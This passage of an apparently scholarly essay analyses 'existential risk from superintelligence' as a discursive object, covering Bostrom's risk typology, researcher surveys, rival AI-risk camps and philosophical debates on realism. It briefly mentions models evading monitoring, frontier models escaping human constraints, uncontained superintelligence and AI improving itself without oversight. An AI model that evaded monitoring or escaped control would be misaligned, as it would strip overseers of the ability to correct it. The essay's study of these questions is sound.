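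No authority of delimitation exists yet either. Each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply two loss curves fall but not the loss values. Kaplan proposed also measuring general capability, how well models evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and he suggested a role for outside evaluators. He wanted above all to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Good had inferred this process from a definition in 1965, and in 2026 laboratories were discussing which measurements they could use to detect it early.

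### A class of dangers with one outcome

The term "existential risk" has a clearer starting point. Bostrom presented the idea at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. He invited comments in a notice on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and wondered whether the talk might become a white paper. He thanked Gubrud, among others, in the published version.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, arrived at the concept by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. A risk is "endurable" if those affected can recover and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples their prospects for good. He gave an example for each combination except the last:

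| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop into what he called posthumanity, a much more capable successor to present human life. In a "shriek", they reach posthumanity but realise only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things we value.

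His list of bangs, ordered roughly from most to least probable, includes the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, badly programmed superintelligence, engineered viruses, natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming. Astronomers, epidemiologists and military strategists had studied some of these dangers for decades, each with their own instruments and institutions. An asteroid and an arms race have no common cause, and no single method would detect both. Bostrom could put them in one list because he classified dangers by their outcome. In Foucault's terms, this classification is a new grid of specification for objects that mostly existed already.

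The grid also excludes catastrophes from which humanity as a whole could recover, even though they can kill many millions of people. Bostrom therefore did not count a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years, or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential risks. He called such events extremely horrible, but described the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

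The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* treats the risk of extinction as one part of existential risk, which also covers a collapse without recovery and some lasting dystopias. The review uses a later definition of Bostrom's, which refers to "premature" extinction and to the loss of "desirable" development. These words show that anyone who applies the concept has to judge what future is worth having. Bostrom admitted in 2002 that classifying an outcome as a shriek requires such a judgment. He also counted a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster, though many people content with ordinary human life would not.

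*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) focuses on extinction partly to avoid such disputes. Critch and Krueger considered extinction more concrete than a general catastrophe, and thought most people agree that preventing it is important. But even extinction is hard to classify when AI is the cause. If a superintelligence killed everyone, intelligence that began on Earth would continue in the machine. This might not count as annihilation under the first half of Bostrom's 2002 definition, so to call it an existential catastrophe we would have to say that the machine had squandered the potential of intelligent life.

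### How the risk got a percentage

Bostrom added probability to scope and intensity as a third dimension of risk, and by probability he meant the best current subjective estimate. His example was the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which some of the scientists had worried might set the atmosphere on fire. We now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counted the test as an existential risk because people at the time could not be sure. So a statement about an existential risk can be correct even if the disaster was physically impossible. Its correctness depends on the state of people's knowledge, which is part of what Foucault would call the statement's referential.

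This allowed writers to put very different evidence on one scale. Astronomers can estimate from craters and observations that a body at least one kilometre across hits the Earth about once in half a million years. For natural causes of extinction in general, Critch and Krueger used Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, the rule gives the chance that it will happen in the next one as

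1 / (*n* + 2)

People have survived the last 100 centuries, so the chance of natural extinction in the next is about 1/102, or 1%, a figure that was regarded as an upper bound. Bostrom had already warned against relying too heavily on such a record, because nobody could observe the extinction of their own species.

Superintelligence has no comparable record, so researchers ask people for forecasts. Critch and Krueger quote a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of it arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, though researchers from Asia expected it in 30 years and those from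 North America in 74.

Respondents then assumed that such machines would exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median was 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "good", 10% for "bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Each median was calculated separately, so they need not add up to 100%. Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, and used several wordings to ask about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The medians were 5% or 10% depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

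These numbers are good evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously, but weak evidence of how likely it is, because the respondents had no past cases to check their judgement against, and those who replied may differ from those who did not. The 5% figure is the chance of disaster *if* the machines are built, and since extinction appears only as an example in brackets, respondents could have had other extremely bad outcomes in mind. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of all existential disasters together below 25%. He offered this as a subjective opinion, and the survey answers are subjective opinions too.

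### A statement, a lawsuit and a party journal

By 2023 a single sentence could bring the object into politics. That May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament.

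The sentence is short enough for people with very different theories to sign. It contains neither "superintelligence" nor "existential", and it leaves out how AI would cause extinction and how likely this is. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war follows Bostrom's practice of listing dangers by outcome. It also suggests a model for governments, which already have treaties and agencies for both.

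On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Executives who signed the 2023 sentence were urging governments to act, but in a complaint the same kind of warning becomes evidence of what a company knew about its product. Judges might decide the case without estimating the chance of extinction, much as courts could rule on Cornier without settling what monomania was.

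Another institution, the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay on these risks that month in its theory journal, Qiushi. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The intelligence explosion began as an inference by one statistician, Good, and a party journal could now present it to officials as a problem of governance. However, one essay does not establish what the Chinese government will do.

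### What it took to join them

Several things had to be in place before people could argue about the claim that "superintelligence is an existential risk", although it may now sound like a single idea.

The machine had to be dangerous without being hostile. Good's word "docile" suggests that the danger depends on the machine's temperament, but in Bostrom's 2002 example the danger comes from its goal. Somebody asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and to do so it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine also needed power over everybody, since otherwise the harm would be local. Bostrom assumed this power, writing that such a machine could annihilate humankind if its intellectual advantage gave it the power to do so. Much of the later dispute concerns that assumption, because a brilliant mind may still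 depend on people for electricity, materials and access.

The idea of existential risk added two more conditions. People needed a notion of probability that applies to events without precedent, and a category of threats that could include both machines and asteroids.

A remark Good made in a 1959 report on automata is awkward for this account. He mentioned machine intelligence and the extermination of the human race in consecutive sentences, more than forty years before Bostrom's paper, and Vinge also named extinction as one possibility. People could therefore connect the two ideas without the category of existential risk, but they needed it for later work such as ranking the danger against nuclear war, putting a percentage on it or founding an organisation to reduce it. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues began with Good's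 intelligence explosion and gave their institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from it.

The main effect of classing superintelligence as an existential risk is that people can no longer rely on learning from mistakes. Bostrom argued that trial and error is useless against existential risks because there may be no chance to correct the first error. Engineers normally improve a technology by studying its failures, but if superintelligence belongs in this category, people have to show that it is safe before they build it. This reasoning underlies both the 2025 call for a ban and OpenAI's proposed limits.

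The join also makes the claim less probable than either part may suggest. The chance of an existential catastrophe through superintelligence is

P(people build it) × P(catastrophe, if they build it)

Someone who gives the first a 50% chance and the second a 5% chance should arrive at 2.5%. A sceptic can dispute either probability. The two objects also don't have to go together, since Critch and Krueger argue that AI could cause human extinction without reaching general or even human-level intelligence. People could sign the 2023 sentence whether or not they accepted that argument.

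Existential risk also gained from being joined to superintelligence. Unlike an asteroid, superintelligence has developers, with addresses, investors and published plans, who can be sued or asked to sign a statement. It is also the only item on Bostrom's list that he recommended developing early. He thought that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help with the other risks, for instance by speeding up defences against nanotechnology. Good had opened his 1965 paper with much the same thought. People who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to hurry it can therefore start from the same premise, that it would be powerful enough to determine whether humanity survives. Altman and Brockman tried to hold both positions, giving their belief in human control of the future as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

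## Whether the rival camps on AI risk share one discourse

Three groups do most of the public arguing about AI risk. Some people fear that AI will lead to human extinction. Accelerationists want faster progress and regard regulation as the greater danger. Critics of present harms study what AI already does, such as monitoring workers and rejecting applicants because of biased software, and many of them think talk of extinction is a distraction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people signed it. According to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), some of the most deeply felt criticism of the letter came from other researchers trying to reduce AI's risks to society.

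Perhaps these groups speak from different discourses, and "risk" refers to two different kinds of object. Or perhaps some or all of them hold opposed strategies formed by the same rules, as the Physiocrats and Utilitarists did. This matters in practice because opponents can usually recognise each other's evidence if they share a discourse, but otherwise they may keep citing facts that have no bearing on what the other side means.

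Both answers have some support. Bristow and colleagues trace the critics' work to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. They trace the fear of uncontrollable AI to mid-twentieth-century problems of control and to a community devoted to reducing existential risk. The two groups have often had little contact, and their values differ. The critics give priority to people who bear the heaviest burdens, while those who fear uncontrollable AI mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations.

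On the other side, *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses what leading optimists and pessimists said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, and concludes that they differ mainly over causes and forecasts rather than morals. This suggests that the two camps are answering the same question differently. But the guests were all talking to the same host, who is likely to have asked them similar things, so separate discourses would be hard to detect there.

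### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text from each group. They chose MIRI for those who fear extinction and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for the critics of present harms. Accelerationists have few formal organisations, so for them Oldenburg and Papyshev used a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. They compared the texts on four points:

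| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | extinction, unless people halt or strictly control development | endless growth and abundance | technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Society | laboratories do not take the danger seriously | entrepreneurs and free markets benefit everyone | affected communities should share leadership and resources |
| Science and technology | AI takes over research and escapes human control | more technology can solve any material problem | research is political, and it is sometimes right not to build |
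| What people can do | agree on a worldwide "off switch" | remove the obstacles to innovation | organise, and refuse harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR's researchers all treat the future as fixed unless people act as each recommends. This is weak evidence of a common discourse, because anyone who gives a warning and a remedy will say something similar. It is more telling that MIRI and Andreessen both expect intelligence to grow in a self-reinforcing way, which MIRI fears and Andreessen celebrates. DAIR's researchers, however, don't build on that expectation. The comparison also covers only three texts, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call it a snapshot.

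In a much larger study, *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, the earliest from 2018. They used a computer model to find clusters of words with related meanings. They also interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and found that whether to slow AI down or speed it up was one of three main debates. People on opposite sides of this debate can use the same clusters. For example, an entrepreneur might combine talk of graphics chips with talk of a fourth industrial revolution, while a critic might combine it with talk of fear.

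Anthis and colleagues also describe how a warning about AI can help the industry it was meant to restrain. Someone argues that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry. Others repeat only the first part, which excites investors. Their example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of slowing AI down, whom Sam Altman has described as critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They offer this as a plausible mechanism and did not measure its effect. Still, it would be hard for one side to reuse the other's claim if the two were talking about different things.

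Shared vocabulary alone is weak evidence that the rival camps share a discourse. Foucault insisted that he deliberately left words out of his analysis, just as he left out things. A study of what "melancholia" meant to doctors would not explain how crime became a matter for medical experts. Similarly, clusters of words show which terms people have available when they talk about AI, but we also have to ask who may use those terms and what they may do with them.

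### Who has standing to speak

The head of a laboratory can speak about systems that few outsiders have seen, and can decide what to build next. O'Sullivan points out in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the loudest warnings come from the people building the technology, and argues that these warnings make them seem indispensable. Formal position alone does not explain this standing. In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman, but employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and he returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the affair was all about profit. The events show at least that Altman's standing depended more on staff and investors than on the board.

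A forum writer can gain standing by convincing readers, without a laboratory or a degree. Yudkowsky gained his largely this way, and academics now cite him. An academic critic relies on a university post and peer review, and sometimes on independence from the industry. This independence can harm a career. Bristow and colleagues report that some people have suffered professionally for raising algorithmic harms, often at the hands of companies that now invest in the other camp's concerns.

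Academic journals are one place where the critics and those who fear extinction might meet. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026) examines who writes there about existential risk from AI. The researchers searched the indexes Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 for terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction" together with AI. The search returned 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of them read each paper in the final sample, using a common coding sheet.

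Bareis and colleagues found that computer scientists and engineers, together with some analytical philosophers, dominate this literature. Hardly any of the papers discuss the money, chips or politics that AI depends on. Critics seem to publish elsewhere.

The study doesn't count authors by discipline, so its account of who dominates rests on the reviewers' judgement. The search also helped produce the result, because someone who studies biased hiring software has little reason to write "human extinction", and the reviewers kept only papers mainly about existential risk. Critics are not entirely missing, either. The announcement by Fribourg's Human-IST institute, *AI going rogue?* (2026), refers to a "complete lack of interdisciplinarity", but the article itself discusses several exceptions. Even if the camps published in entirely separate journals, that would not settle whether they share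 one discourse, since the Physiocrats also had their own journal.

Bareis and colleagues argue that a calculated probability seems objective and gives the forecaster the standing of an expert. Many critics reject the role of forecaster, objecting that nobody has the evidence to put a probability on catastrophe. Other sceptics accept the role but forecast a low probability. An essay in the magazine Noema, for example, argues that extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely" because such a machine would meet many physical limits.

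An evaluator has access to a model and a test that others can repeat. More than one camp can take this position. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body, works on loss of control as well as misuse and bias. Critics of benchmarks dispute what this kind of evidence can support, complaining that people draw conclusions about general ability from success at particular tasks.

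The camps differ most clearly in the role they give to people whom AI has already harmed. DAIR wants members of affected communities to help choose the research problem, design the study and publish the results, and to be paid for it. Their experience of harm gives them standing to speak. Those who fear extinction have no equivalent group, because nobody can speak as a survivor of it. Andreessen's manifesto has none either, since it credits builders and entrepreneurs with knowing what society needs.

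### What each camp accepts, borrows and remembers

The camps share much of their field of presence, the statements from elsewhere that a discourse takes up, whether to accept or reject them. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning who warns of losing control of AI, accepts that there is a general consensus on regulating AI to protect the public from discrimination and disinformation. He says the deep disagreement among scientists is over loss of control. So at least some of those who fear extinction accept the critics' main claims, although they may make little use of them. The critics discuss the claims about extinction mostly to correct them. Andreessen dismisses both groups, and calls people who worry about safety or inequality "Luddites" or communists.

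The camps differ more in what they borrow from other discourses. Those who fear extinction took the utility function from decision theory, where it ranks possible outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. Yudkowsky and others used it to describe an AI's goals, and argued that almost any goal would give a machine reason to seek power and resources. The critics borrow far more from sociology and the history of colonialism. Deepak, one of Anthis's interviewees, compared today's AI companies with the British merchants who bought cheap cotton in India and sold it back as cloth.

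O'Sullivan traces the idea of intelligence as pure calculation to the RAND Corporation, where strategists planned for nuclear war in the 1950s. Campaigners who warn of human extinction still compare AI with nuclear weapons, an analogy that critics call faulty. People who want faster AI development use a version of it too when they describe AI as an arms race that their country must win. More than one camp also appeals to evolution. Andreessen describes the market as an "exploratory, evolutionary, adaptive system", while the sceptics in Noema think that predictions of extinction depend on dubious assumptions about how life and intelligence evolve.

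Unlike the other sources, fiction is mainly something people accuse others of using. Andreessen associates his opponents with Frankenstein and the Terminator, and O'Sullivan connects forecasts of superintelligence with Isaac Asimov and the computer HAL. Some practitioners refer to fiction more openly. Charles, an interviewee, told Anthis that he hoped for a future like *Star Trek*, where Captain Kirk is the master of his computer, and not like *WALL-E*, where people have become slaves to technology.

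The camps may disagree about which ideas are history and which are still active. Some critics argue that the whole concern with alignment is rooted in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by selective breeding. The people they accuse reply that this confuses separate ideas. O'Sullivan also recalls the many researchers since the mid-twentieth century who promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. Their mistakes are a good reason to distrust confident dates, though a weaker one now that models solve open problems in mathematics.

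### Intelligence and alignment

*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts on AI: 13 by enthusiasts, ten by "catastrophists", five by critics and three that present several views. Bill Gates, an enthusiast, expected a machine that could do everything a human brain can, without practical limits on its memory or speed. Bengio and others warned that AI systems can act faster than people, absorb more knowledge and exist in millions of copies. Their description closely resembles Gates's, although he meant his as a promise.

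Garibay-Petersen and colleagues identify two assumptions behind such comparisons: that people can measure intelligence and that machines can replicate it. Critics often question the first. Some also describe language models as "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns of words without understanding them. These critics do not accept a higher test score as evidence that a machine has more of the intelligence people have.

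Some writers also extend the word "intelligence" from minds to markets. Andreessen admiringly calls the market "a form of intelligence". In one of the few critical papers in the Fribourg sample, Leggett warns that the corporate economy is a machine already better than any human being at manipulating people, and in that sense a superintelligence.

The camps disagree more deeply about alignment. Those who fear extinction use the word to mean giving a powerful machine goals compatible with human ones. Bristow and colleagues collect several objections to the word. It suggests two well-defined things that engineers have to bring into line, yet it is unclear whether AI should follow what people say they want, what they choose or what is good for them. These can differ, because people who have long been disadvantaged may learn to expect less than they should. The word can also be a euphemism, as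 when someone calls software that unfairly damages a person's credit score "misaligned".

O'Sullivan adds that talk of alignment assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political. Accelerationists can do without the concept if they trust the market to make models trustworthy. Davood, another interviewee, thought that a company would struggle to sell an untrustworthy model.

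The propositions that the camps put forward are a better guide to whether they share a discourse than a broad question they have in common. We could say that they all ask how to make powerful technology serve people, and answer with better goals, more competition or a right of refusal. But that question is so broad that it also covers disputes over railways and medicine.

### Where the division lies

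MIRI and Andreessen share several specific beliefs: that intelligence comes in degrees, that machines can have more of it than people, that more intelligence brings more power over the world, and that progress in AI can speed up further progress. MIRI concludes that people must stop developing AI, while Andreessen concludes that they must develop it faster. As with the two theories of value, the same beliefs lead to incompatible policies, which is a good reason to treat the two positions on AI as opposed strategies within one discourse.

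Some critics also belong to the same discourse. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose work is in the Fribourg sample, rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion because hardware was improving more slowly and researchers were getting less for their effort. His opponents can answer him with figures of the same kind, such as the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's training results. Both sides can see why these figures matter, although they would not refute Thorstad, who argued about long-run limits.

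How fast models improve hardly matters to DAIR's central claims. If a model improved seven times as fast, we still would not know whether a community wanted it, who did the work or whether anyone could refuse it. DAIR's objects are relations between people and institutions, and its speakers include people who would have no standing as forecasters. It seems right to call this a different discourse. The division therefore falls within the critics' camp, between those who dispute the forecasts and those who study other objects, though one person may do both.

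One attempt to bridge the divide is *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). It contrasts a decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms build up until society collapses, and argues that the accumulative view can reconcile positions that seem incompatible. If so, people don't have to choose between concern about present harms and concern about existential risk. But the reconciliation is partly on the existential-risk camp's terms. It counts biased software among existential risks because the software might eventually contribute to a collapse, whereas DAIR's researchers would count the injustice to an applicant as a harm even if society were never in danger.

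Bristow and colleagues point to more practical common ground. Both camps they describe doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same regulations. This agreement could help pass laws, but people can support the same law for unrelated reasons.

### Which thresholds the field has crossed

Research on existential risk from AI has probably crossed the threshold of positivity, which requires a single system for forming statements. Since I. J. Good, writers have defined a machine by comparison with people, inferred what it would do and asked whether anyone could stop it. Bareis and colleagues found that the literature is fragmented and often uses AGI, singularity and superintelligence interchangeably. But Foucault did not require agreed definitions, and the psychiatrists he studied had many such disagreements.

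The case for epistemologization is also fairly strong. Hecker's *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* describes existential-risk research as an emerging genre that seeks an integrative, scientific framework. Its practitioners run surveys and publish in reviewed journals, and governments have used related measures as a model. Oldenburg and Papyshev mention a 2023 American executive order that made 10²⁶ computing operations a trigger for regulation. But Bareis and colleagues found that even reviewed papers sometimes assume machine consciousness without evidence. That is a serious complaint about quality, but a discourse can cross the threshold of epistemologization even if its claims to verification fail.

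Some statements in the field come closer to Foucault's threshold of scientificity than others. A model's loss on a given text has an exact definition, but claims about superintelligence are much less precise. Bareis and colleagues hold that nobody can verify or falsify the hypotheses in this debate, which goes slightly too far, because a forecast with a date can fail. Vinge's will have failed if no superhuman intelligence has appeared by the end of 2030. But researchers have no agreed rules for deriving a probability of extinction from measurements of present models, so the field as a whole has not crossed the threshold.

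The discourse has not reached formalization either, despite some real mathematics. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, also in the Fribourg sample, used the theory of computation to argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will be contained. Turing had shown that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that the same is true of whether a program will harm people. A developer might still be able to check a particular machine, since the result only rules out a method that works for all of them. The proof also takes its axioms from computer science, and it works for almost any behaviour one might define as harm.

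## Whether things exist apart from the discourse about them

A field can have recognised experts and settled procedures even if the thing it studies does not exist. Psychiatrists had both for homicidal monomania, and later decided that there was no such illness. Foucault's rules of formation explain how people came to speak of an object, but do not settle what existed before they did. His readers have answered that question in two main ways. On the constitutive reading, nothing is an object of any kind except within some discourse. On the realist reading, discourse forms our descriptions and categories, but many of the things we describe exist and act independently of it.

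### What Foucault wrote about things

Readers who take Foucault to mean that discourse creates its objects can cite the best-known phrase in *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969), which describes discourses as "practices that systematically form the objects of which they speak". Taken alone, the phrase suggests that doctors made diseases by talking about them. But Foucault then granted that people use signs to designate things, and said he wanted to describe what else people do with signs.

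Foucault's wish to "dispense with 'things'" is also narrower in context than it sounds. He was setting aside the history of the referent, here madness itself, but he called such a history "no doubt possible" and did not want to rule it out at the outset. He could hardly have written that if he thought the words had never referred to anything.

In a footnote to this passage, Foucault explained that he was writing against a theme of his earlier book on madness, especially its preface. There he had hoped to get back to a point before reason and madness separated, and to recover what madness was like before doctors took charge of it. By 1969 he no longer wanted to look for a primitive experience that later discourse had translated, distorted or repressed. Someone can give up that search and still believe that many people in the asylums were ill.

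Elsewhere in the book, Foucault wrote about events and diseases as if they were simply there. He was answering the complaint that archaeology freezes history, and he agreed that the cholera epidemic of 1832, which killed some 18,000 people in Paris, was an event that concerned medicine. He took the epidemic as given and explained what doctors were able to do with it. Because they already worked by the rules of clinical medicine, they could reorganise a whole domain of medical objects, record cases in new ways, abandon the concept of inflammation and settle an old dispute about fevers.

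Listing the changes in medicine between 1790 and 1815, Foucault wrote that doctors at last isolated and named some diseases "perhaps as old as the world", including tuberculosis. The remark is only an aside, so it shows what Foucault assumed rather than what he argued. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that a disease begins when doctors form it as an object, because doctors can isolate a disease only if it already exists.

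Foucault also described some practices, such as those of governments, as external to medical discourse and "not themselves of a discursive order". Governments, he wrote, opened up new places for medicine to look for new objects such as damaged tissue, but did not impose those objects on it. These places included the conscript armies of the Revolution and Napoleon.

Foucault's later statements support both answers. In a lecture in Paris in 1979, he said he had tried to show how practices could turn what does not exist, such as madness, into something. At Berkeley in 1983, he said that he was not denying the reality of madness or crime, and that something real had been the target of regulation. By then he was asking how "certain things (behavior, phenomena, processes) became a problem" (quoted in *On Problematization*), and presumably they must exist in some form first.

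As Webb recounts, Foucault had argued in *The Order of Things* that modern thinkers swing between holding that the truth about an object determines what a true discourse says of it and holding that philosophical discourse determines the truth about the object. He wanted a method that would free him from having to choose, which may be why he never settled the matter. Archaeologists, in his sense, don't have to choose in order to describe how doctors spoke, but their readers may still want to know whether the patients were ill.

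### An earthquake and a falling brick

The fullest case for the constitutive reading comes from political theory. In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy*, first published in 1985, Laclau and Mouffe (2001) argued against the Marxist view that society forms a whole ultimately determined by the economy. They took over Foucault's idea of a discursive formation but widened "discourse" to include actions and physical things as well as words. They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which one builder calls out "slab" and another brings a slab. The word, the fetching and the slab are all parts of one activity, and Laclau and Mouffe note that the idea of a building-stone is not enough to put up a building.

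They therefore thought Foucault was inconsistent in separating discursive from non-discursive practices. He had written that clinical discourse itself set up the relations between the doctor's status, the hospital and the position of the observer. If so, the hospital gets its role in medicine from discourse. Anyone who looks closely at an institution or a technique will find only more things whose roles depend on their relations to one another.

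Foucault could reply that a hospital may have a role in medical discourse and also have other relations. It has to buy bread and pay laundresses whatever its doctors think about fevers. Laclau and Mouffe would count the buying and paying as discourse too, because they mean something to the people who do them. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how widely to use the word "discourse", and Foucault's distinction between discourse and other relations is consistent with his narrower use of it.

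They go further when they discuss physical events. An earthquake or a falling brick certainly exists, they write, in the sense that it happens here and now regardless of anyone's will. But whether it is a "natural phenomenon" or an expression of God's anger depends on a discourse. They deny only that things could "constitute themselves as objects outside any discursive condition of emergence."

After the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, many preachers called for repentance, while Immanuel Kant wrote essays about gases in underground caverns. They agreed that the ground had shaken and that thousands were dead, but disagreed about what sort of event it was, and so about what would count as evidence and what people should do next. Laclau and Mouffe would say that each side had a different object, although there was one earthquake.

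### Geras and the charge of idealism

The Marxist political theorist Norman Geras thought this amounted to denying the external world. In *Post-Marxism?*, a long attack on the book, Geras (1987) accused Laclau and Mouffe of "shame-faced idealism", idealism here being the view that reality depends on thought. He reasoned that if every object is constituted as an object of discourse, then objects owe what they are to discourse, and anything people have never spoken, written or thought about does not exist.

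In *Post-Marxism Without Apologies*, Laclau and Mouffe answered that this does not follow, because Geras had confused the being of a thing with its existence. A stone exists independently of any social relations, but it is a projectile, a hammer or something to admire only in relation to people who treat it in those ways. Without human beings, the things we call stones would still be there, but they would not be "stones", because there would be no mineralogy and no language to distinguish them from anything else. Laclau and Mouffe called their position "unequivocally realist" on whether a world exists outside thought.

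This reply refutes the charge as Geras put it. But Laclau and Mouffe use "being" for several kinds of fact, and their argument is much stronger for some kinds than for others.

The claim that discourse forms its objects works best for roles. A ball is a football only where people play by certain rules, and a diamond is a commodity only where people trade. Realists can accept this. The claim is harder to defend for classes. People could have sorted minerals differently, and in the past they did, so it is a historical fact that we have the class "stone". But it does not follow that a given lump belongs to that class because of us. Similarly, people invented the metre, which lets us give the height of Mont Blanc as about 4,800 metres, but inventing it did not make the mountain taller than the hills around it.

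The argument is weakest for properties such as weight and hardness. Laclau and Mouffe write that a mountain can be a refuge, a place for a tour or a source of minerals because it exists. A soap bubble also exists, but nobody can shelter behind it or mine it, so these uses must also depend on what a mountain is like. If hardness belongs to a thing's being, and being comes only from discourse, it is unclear how a falling rock could crush a plant on an uninhabited island. If hardness belongs to a thing's existence, then existence is more than the bare "it" that Laclau and Mouffe describe, and they would have to accept most of the realist's position.

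Laclau and Mouffe could answer that nobody can state that a rock is hard without a concept of hardness, which has its own history. Mineralogists have ranked minerals by which scratches which since Friedrich Mohs proposed his scale in 1812. Stating that a rock is hard does require the concept, but quartz scratched softer minerals long before there were people to rank them. Laclau and Mouffe seem to rely on such facts themselves. They say that when someone kicks a ball in the street and then in a match, "the physical fact is the same", which could not be true if each setting determined everything about the kick.

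Geras had also asked what makes discourse itself possible. Laclau and Mouffe called the question meaningless, like asking a believer what makes God possible, because discourse is the horizon within which anything has being. Yet people began to speak long after the planet formed, and they needed lungs, brains and air to do so. Biologists who study how speech evolved therefore seem to be asking a sensible question about its conditions. A constitutive reader can point out that "lungs" and "brains" are terms of biological discourse, but biologists use these terms to say that creatures breathed before anybody described them.

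In *Ex-Marxism Without Substance*, Geras replied that no reasonably careful reader could have mistaken his criticisms, and he restated them one by one. One was that Laclau and Mouffe habitually confronted Marxism with "spurious, absurdly rigid antitheses". He was criticizing their treatment of Marxist theory, but the criticism also fits the choice they offer between a bare existence, about which we can say nothing, and a being that comes entirely from discourse.

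### A pharaoh with tuberculosis

Tuberculosis, which Foucault mentioned only in passing, is the main example in a more radical argument by Bruno Latour, a French sociologist and philosopher of science. In 1976 French scientists treated the mummy of Ramses II for a fungus after it arrived in Paris. In *On the Partial Existence of Existing and Nonexisting Objects*, Latour accepts for the sake of argument the diagnosis that Ramses died of tuberculosis, and asks how anyone in ancient Egypt could have died of a bacillus that Robert Koch discovered in 1882. We would notice the anachronism at once if someone said that a machine gun or a Wall Street crash had killed the pharaoh.

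Latour argues in this essay that "Ramses II died of tuberculosis" is true only together with the practical conditions that give it its truth. This is subtler than the view people often attribute to him, that Ramses could not have died of tuberculosis. He holds that Koch's bacillus can be extended into the past, but only if somebody brings the mummy into a hospital, X-rays the lungs and sterilises the bones with cobalt-60. He therefore rejects the view that the bacillus was simply there all along until Koch found it. He equally rejects the view that we may say only that French scientists began in 1976 to interpret the death in this way, while the true cause remains known only by an Egyptian word that nobody can translate.

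Latour is right that historians often leave this work out. A claim about a disease in ancient Egypt needs instruments and trained people just as much as a claim about a patient in the next room. But this is the work of finding out about the disease. He reaches his stronger conclusion, that the objects themselves have a history as well as their discovery, by treating scientific objects like technological ones. We might reject that comparison, since ancient Egypt had no machine guns because nobody had made one, while the bacillus could exist there without anyone making it.

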